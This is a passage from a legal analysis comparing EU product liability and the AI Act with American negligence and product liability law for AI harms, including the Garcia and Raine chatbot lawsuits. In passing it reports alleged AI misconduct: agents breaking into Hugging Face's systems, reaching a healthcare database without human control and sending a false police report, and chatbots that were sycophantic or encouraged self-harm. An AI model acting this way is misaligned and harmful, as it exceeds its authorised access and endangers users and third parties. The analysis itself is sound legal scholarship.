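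The owner's fault can reduce the claim. If the owner negligently failed to install an update that would have fixed the weakness, a court might award less than €20,000 or nothing. Under Article 15, a manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract, including through its terms of service.

Article 13 applies only once the claimant has established a defect. The provider then cannot excuse the defective product by blaming a criminal who used it, but criminal use does not make a product defective under Article 13.

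### Comparison with Article 55

| | Product Liability Directive | Article 55 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Injury, property damage or loss of private data suffered by an individual | Systemic risks at Union level |
| Basis of responsibility | A defect, even if the provider was careful | Failure to carry out duties such as evaluation and mitigation |
| Main standard | The safety that the public is entitled to expect | What a careful provider should foresee, assess and mitigate |
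| Criminal use | Generally outside foreseeable use, but no excuse for a defect | Part of the assessment |
| Consequence | Compensation | A fine, or an order to restrict or recall the model |

A provider that complies fully with the AI Act can still be liable for a defective model. Suppose it carries out an exemplary assessment and correctly estimates that one conversation in ten million will lead to a serious injury. With 500 million conversations a year, about 50 people will be injured. That may not be a systemic risk, but each of the 50 can sue, and the quality of the assessment is no defence if the model was defective. A provider can also breach the Act without injuring anyone. If it never tests whether its model helps people make biological weapons, it breaches Article 55 even if nobody is hurt.

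Article 55 and the directive also differ in what must be foreseeable. Under Article 55, a provider need not assess a harm that no careful provider could have anticipated. Under the directive, only the use has to be foreseeable, so a manufacturer is liable for a surprising failure in ordinary use unless it can meet the much stricter test in Article 11.

### Whether a breach of Article 55 helps to prove a defect

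No court has decided whether a breach of Article 55 of the AI Act can establish that a model is defective. A claimant would benefit most from the presumption of defectiveness for products that breach mandatory safety requirements, but Article 55 does not fit it well. The presumption applies if "the product does not comply", whereas most of Article 55 concerns what the provider does. For example, a provider that reports an incident late breaches the article, but the delay does not make the model less safe. The requirement must also be intended to protect against the risk of the claimant's damage, and a provider would argue that Article 55 protects the Union from large-scale harm, not an individual patient from a wrong dose.

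The claimant could answer that public health consists of the health of individual people, and that mitigation and cybersecurity affect the product directly. This argument is persuasive if the provider's own assessment called for a filter, the provider released the model without it, and the claimant suffered the harm the filter would have prevented. The presumption probably does not apply to breaches of the other duties. A departure from the Code cannot trigger the presumption by itself, because the Code is voluntary.

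The new ban in Article 5(1a) of the AI Act is a better candidate for a product safety requirement, because it sets requirements for the AI system itself and protects the people whom the images depict. If strangers use a poorly protected image generator to undress a woman in photographs and she develops diagnosed depression, the directive covers that kind of damage. If a court accepts the ban as a product safety requirement, it would presume the generator defective, and under Article 13 the strangers' guilt would not reduce the provider's liability.

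Even without a presumption, a breach of Article 55 can be useful evidence. Article 7 requires courts to consider relevant safety requirements and any recall or other safety intervention by an authority. They would therefore have to consider an AI Office order restricting a model, although under recital 34 such an order does not create a presumption. Skipping an evaluation could also undermine the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, especially if other companies had found the same defect with that evaluation.

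### Whether claimants could obtain Model Reports

A signatory's Model Report would be very valuable to a claimant because it shows what the provider knew when it released the model. Since the provider has a copy, the report is evidence "at the defendant's disposal" under Article 9. The directive makes no exception for documents written for a regulator.

A court would still be unlikely to order disclosure of the whole report. It has to limit disclosure to what is necessary and consider third parties' interests and the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. The woman with the medicine claim might get the results on hallucination and medical questions, but she doesn't need the section on pathogens, and publishing it could endanger other people. Under recital 45, the court can redact documents or restrict who sees them and who attends the hearings.

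A report could help either the claimant or the provider. If the provider listed wrong medical advice as a known weakness, it can hardly claim later that the defect was undiscoverable. The report supports that defence if a thorough search with the best available methods did not find the defect.

Providers might respond by writing less candid reports, leaving out doubts that a regulator needs to know about but a company's lawyers would rather omit. Vague reports are also risky for providers, because the AI Office can fine them for misleading information, and a provider that withholds relevant evidence from a court faces a presumption that its product was defective. A sensible compromise would be for courts to order disclosure of test results more readily than disclosure of the provider's speculation about remote risks.

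### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. This reply does not address compensation, which an injured person has to seek under laws other than the AI Act.

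Without that directive, national law governs the claims that product liability leaves out, including claims by companies, claims for purely financial loss and many claims for discrimination. In Germany, according to the Bundesregierung, product liability exists alongside liability under the Civil Code for harm caused intentionally or negligently. A breach of Article 55 may be more useful in a negligence claim, because a missed evaluation or an ignored warning is evidence of negligence. But the claimant usually has to prove negligence without the new directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions, and the result may vary between countries.

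Harm from models under test is another gap. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Under Article 11(1)(a) of the directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. An internal research model that breaks into someone's computer would probably fall within that exemption. Hugging Face could not have used the directive anyway, because it is a company. If it sued OpenAI in Europe over the July break-in, it would have to rely on national law and probably prove fault.

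## Foreseeability and misuse in negligence and American product liability

To prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused the damage. The best-known lawsuits over harm linked to chatbots are American, and they usually combine negligence and product liability claims. American product liability law depends more on whether a risk was foreseeable than European law does.

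### How negligence uses foreseeability

Judges use foreseeability to decide whether a duty existed, whether the defendant took enough care, and whether the harm was too remote from the carelessness.

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel from his arms. The parcel contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales fell on Helen Palsgraf, who was standing well away on the platform. New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the majority that the railway owed her no duty regarding the parcel, because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone standing where she was. William Andrews, dissenting, thought that the duty to take care is owed to everyone. He considered whether her injury was too remote, which he thought depended partly on foreseeability and partly on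 common sense about where liability should stop.

The disagreement matters in practice because American judges usually decide whether there was a duty, while juries usually decide whether harm was too remote. A company that persuades a judge it had no duty can end a lawsuit before trial.

For the question of care, the judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A precaution is due if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

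B < P × L

Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of injuries in a year, and a $2 million filter would reduce that chance to 4%. The filter would prevent an expected $3 million of harm, so a careful company would install it. A second $2 million filter that reduced the chance from 4% to 3% would prevent an expected $0.5 million of harm, so the company would not have to install it under the formula. The relevant probabilities are those a careful company would have estimated beforehand. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but lawyers on both sides argue about the same quantities.

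In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, the House of Lords held that a defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if the way it happened was unforeseeable. Post Office workers had left an open manhole in Edinburgh, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy of eight knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Their employer was liable because the workers could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though they could not have foreseen the explosion. By the same reasoning, a provider that should have foreseen overdoses from a chatbot's bad arithmetic could not escape liability just because the chatbot had instead confused milligrams with micrograms.

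### The American test for a defective product

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Under section 2, a product can be defective in three ways:

- **Manufacturing.** The product departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer took all possible care.
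- **Design.** A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and its omission makes the product not reasonably safe.
- **Warnings.** Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and their omission makes the product not reasonably safe.

A chatbot might have a manufacturing defect if a faulty update disconnected its safety filter. Its tendency to invent facts fits better as a design defect, because every copy of the model has it. The claimant would then have to propose an alternative design, such as the same chatbot with a check on the doses it recommends. The company could answer that the check would cost too much or block too many harmless questions, so the argument resembles the one under Hand's formula.

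Under the official comments on section 2, manufacturers must consider foreseeable misuse when they choose a design, but they don't have to guard against every conceivable abuse. Some conduct is so "unreasonable, unusual, and costly to avoid" that they need neither design nor warn against it. A manufacturer can easily foresee that people will stand on the seat of a kitchen chair, but may not have to plan for someone climbing its back like a ladder. A warning is not enough where the manufacturer could reasonably remove the danger through design.

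Even foreseeable misuse can reduce a claimant's compensation. In most states, a jury that finds the user 30% responsible for $1 million of harm would award about $700,000.

Some states do not follow the Restatement's design test. Florida and California, where claimants brought the first prominent chatbot cases, do not require every claimant to prove a reasonable alternative design. Both states also let claimants argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, a standard closer to the European defect test.

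### When someone else commits the crime

A careless person is often not liable for harm that someone else then causes by committing a deliberate crime. If a homeowner forgets to lock a shed and a thief uses an axe from it in a robbery, the homeowner will not normally have to compensate the victim.

A third party's crime usually does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* states this rule in section 449. For example, a security firm that leaves a warehouse unlocked cannot blame the burglar, because keeping burglars out was its job. Similarly, an AI provider that carelessly disables a filter meant to stop fraudsters will struggle to argue that only the fraudster is responsible for a resulting fraud.

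American law also distinguishes creating a danger from failing to prevent one. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after the disc jockey forced another driver off the road, killing him. California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because its contest had created the danger. By contrast, a company that merely learns of a danger usually has no duty to protect strangers unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the offender. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) recognised such a relationship between psychotherapists and patients, so a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone may have to take steps to protect that person.

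The claimant must still show that the crime would probably not have succeeded without the defendant's carelessness. In the earlier worked example, 31 people succeed at a harmful project without AI and 168 succeed with an unsafeguarded model. For a victim chosen at random from those 168 crimes, the chance that the crime would not have succeeded without the model is about 82%, which is above the usual standard of more likely than not. With safeguards, 45 people succeed, only 14 of them because of the model, so the chance falls to 31%. Courts normally want evidence about the particular crime as well as such averages, and chat logs may provide it.

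### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims proceed. The court had to assume her allegations were true at that stage, so it did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death.

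The defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. Under Florida law, such a duty normally requires custody or control of the person, which Garcia conceded they did not have. The court relied instead on a Florida rule that people have a duty when their conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" and they can control the risk. Garcia's complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers. If so, the company created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app.

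This is a broad idea of duty, closer to Andrews than to Cardozo, and it could apply to almost any widely used chatbot. The requirement of control may limit it. A company that runs its chatbot as an online service can change it at any time, but a provider that lets people download a model controls the risk mainly before release. A claimant would therefore have to focus on the decision to release the model.

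The court also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about its design. Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, offered them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Claims about the ideas or expressions in a conversation would fall outside product liability. That boundary is hard to draw for a language model because training shapes both its mannerisms and the content it writes.

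The court accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed AI technology and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. An allegation that the app used technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough. A provider that helps a customer adapt its model to a product therefore runs a greater risk of liability than one that only publishes research.

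The defendants also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court held that they could rely on their users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to decide at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's side, describes the core issue as whether the language model is a defective product that foreseeably harms young people. The ruling is narrower because it concerns the app's design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, places the ruling in a trend of courts looking at how software functions and extending reasoning from social media cases to AI. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicts the ruling will encourage more lawsuits, though he thinks early victories may give claimants false hope.

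No jury tested the allegations. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) adds that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The court's earlier ruling may persuade other judges, but it does not bind them.

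### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance publication, lists their claims as wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

OpenAI replied in November 2025. According to Futurism, it argued that if the death could be attributed to any cause, that cause was at least partly Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", and that he had broken its terms of service. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT caused the death. The company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts from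 years before he used it. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, responded that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The five terms in OpenAI's defence raise different issues. Whether a use was unauthorised depends on the company's terms, and whether it was unintended depends on the company's plans, but a use can be both and still be foreseeable. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should therefore be treated as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse may still reduce the damages.

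The claim of "unforeseeable use" looks like the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. Teenagers use ChatGPT in large numbers, and some people in distress will tell a chatbot about it. OpenAI's own evidence that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Raine to seek help weakens the claim further, because the chatbot was presumably trained for such conversations. The evidence helps OpenAI on other issues. The referrals may show that the company took care, and Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts bear on whether ChatGPT caused his death.

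On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a California Superior Court judge grouped the Raine case with others against OpenAI so that one court can manage them together. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations are true.

### Later cases about violence

In Garcia and Raine, the user died. Other claims arise from a user's attack on someone else, which directly raises the question of third-party crime. Litigation Conferences' *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Update* (2025) describes a lawsuit over the death of Suzanne Adams, aged 83, whose son killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions. The update says this appears to be the first American wrongful death claim to connect AI with a homicide, and predicts that foreseeability and the duty to warn will be central.

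OpenAI has since faced lawsuits over mass shootings. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss a claim over the April 2025 attack at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in the attack argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

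On 7 December 2026, OpenAI similarly moved to dismiss lawsuits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured dozens in February. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says that victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. OpenAI denies that it has the special duty a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. It also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

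OpenAI's denial that it has a therapist's duty is a reasonable answer to the complaint that it should have called the police. A company with hundreds of millions of users does not know them as a therapist knows a patient. A general duty to report users would also send many of the false alarms described earlier to the police. But the denial does not answer a claim that the chatbot helped or encouraged an attacker. In that case the company's product would have contributed to the danger, as the radio contest did in Weirum, and the claimant would not need to show a special relationship.

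The 1,800 refusals to one person suggest that the safeguards often worked, but so many refusals could also have been a warning. It would take evidence to establish whether anyone at OpenAI saw that warning or should have. By early December, there was no reported finding in any of these shooting cases that ChatGPT caused the deaths.

### Unreliable advice and runaway agents

Other lawsuits concern reliability. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents' claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine before she died. If these accounts are accurate, the misuse defence will be harder to make than in a case about crime, because asking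 a chatbot about medicine is an obvious use and relying on the answer is an easily foreseeable mistake.

State governments have sued too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds, and they dispute its claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". These allegations concern what the company told the public, so the states may not have to prove that a particular injury was foreseeable. The complaints also mention the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

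In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, among other things, that agents acting without human control gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court order about the companies' future conduct instead of damages, so the case resembles regulation more than an ordinary injury claim.

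### Foreseeable harm without liability

Foreseeability does not always create a duty. Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities* discusses a 2026 California Supreme Court decision in cases against the drug company Gilead. The court decided that a drug company need not speed up the release of an allegedly safer alternative. An AI company could cite this decision if claimants say it should have released a safer model sooner. The decision would help the company much less if the model it did release was defective.

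Courts also limit who can sue. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over social media's effects on children, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The Province of British Columbia, one of the claimants in the Tumbler Ridge cases, may face a similar objection if its losses are mainly the cost of helping other people.

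### Comparison with the AI Act

| | American negligence | Restatement, section 2 (design and warnings) | Article 55 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A judge on duty, usually a jury on the rest | Usually a jury | The AI Office, subject to the Court of Justice |
| When | After an injury | After an injury | Before release and throughout the model's life |
| By what knowledge | What a careful company knew or should have known when it acted | What reasonable testing would have revealed by the time of sale | What a careful provider should anticipate at each decision |
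| For which harms | Mainly injury and property damage to particular claimants | Injury and property damage | Systemic risks at Union level |
| With what consequence | Damages, sometimes including punitive damages | Damages, sometimes including punitive damages | A fine, or an order to restrict or recall the model |

An American jury always knows that the harm occurred, so it is more exposed to hindsight bias than an AI Office official who reads a Model Report before the model's release. But the jury has the advantage of examining one actual sequence of events, while the official has to consider many that may never happen.

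A breach of Article 55 would not automatically make a company negligent in an American court. A claimant could still offer the Code as evidence of what careful developers do, especially against a company that signed it. Compliance would help the defendant but would not rule out liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tug owners then supplied them. He reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

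### Whether risk assessments give claimants too much help

American claimants can usually obtain a company's relevant internal documents before trial, and a thorough risk assessment may be the best evidence that a harm was foreseeable. Some companies may therefore prefer not to look for risks, or not to write down what they find.

Recent cases partly support this worry. In Garcia, the court relied on alleged internal research at Google in letting the aiding-and-abetting claim proceed. That claim requires actual knowledge, so a company that had done no research would have been safer from it. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The attorneys general likewise rely on whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known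 of the dangers. Knowledge can also increase the award, since juries may add punitive damages when a company consciously disregards a danger.

Ignorance is a poor defence to negligence, because a company can be negligent in failing to address risks it should have known about. The comments on section 2 of the Restatement hold sellers responsible for knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. Good records can help a defendant show that it considered a risk, tried to reduce it and had sensible reasons for not doing more. OpenAI is already relying on records of refusals and referrals in its defence.

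An invented example shows when the worry is justified. Suppose a chatbot has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that will cause $50 million of injuries, and a $1 million test would reveal it. If the company doesn't test, the victims have a 40% chance of winning in court, so the company's expected liability is 0.2 × 0.4 × $50 million, or $4 million. If the flaw costs $5 million to fix, the expected cost of testing and fixing is $1 million + 0.2 × $5 million, or $2 million, so the company should test even if it cares only about money.

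If the fix costs $30 million, testing and fixing costs an expected $7 million. The company then saves money by not testing, even though the victims' expected losses are $10 million. But if courts treat the failure to test as negligence and the victims' chance of winning rises to 90%, not testing costs the company an expected $9 million, and testing is again cheaper. The incentive to test therefore depends largely on how severely courts treat a failure to test.

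In practice, claimants may struggle to prove what a test would have found, so some incentive to avoid testing probably remains. Regulation reduces this incentive by making assessments compulsory. A signatory of the Code cannot lawfully avoid liability in California by leaving a known risk out of the Model Report it must submit to the AI Office. The signatory may still write a less candid report, because an American court could probably order it to produce its copy.

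Legislators could bar the use of some documents as evidence in damages claims. American law already does this for the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, so that the board can investigate frankly. Claimants can still prove the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule might protect reports of near misses that AI companies share with each other. Protecting all risk assessments would go too far, because victims often have no other way to learn what the company knew.

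### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on AI developers' liability, so these cases depend mainly on state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. A federal duty could help claimants on the issue OpenAI is now raising to seek dismissal, but only if the law let them sue for its breach. The effect of the override would depend on whether "state AI laws" included ordinary negligence and product liability, which judges developed long before AI.

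Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, has drafted a CLAIM Act to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. They now have the least protection because they never chose the product or agreed to its terms.

The latest proposal is a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, probably the bill outlined on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and would not override stronger state laws. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

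If that liability applied even to careful developers, Hugging Face would no longer have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in. Anthropic's incidents would be harder to classify, because the company had told its model to attack what it wrongly described as a simulation. Anthropic intended an attack, but not on a real target, so the bill would need to define "unintended". That word would probably also exclude many cases of misuse, such as when a model gives a criminal the help they asked for. The victim might then still have to prove negligence or a defect under state law.
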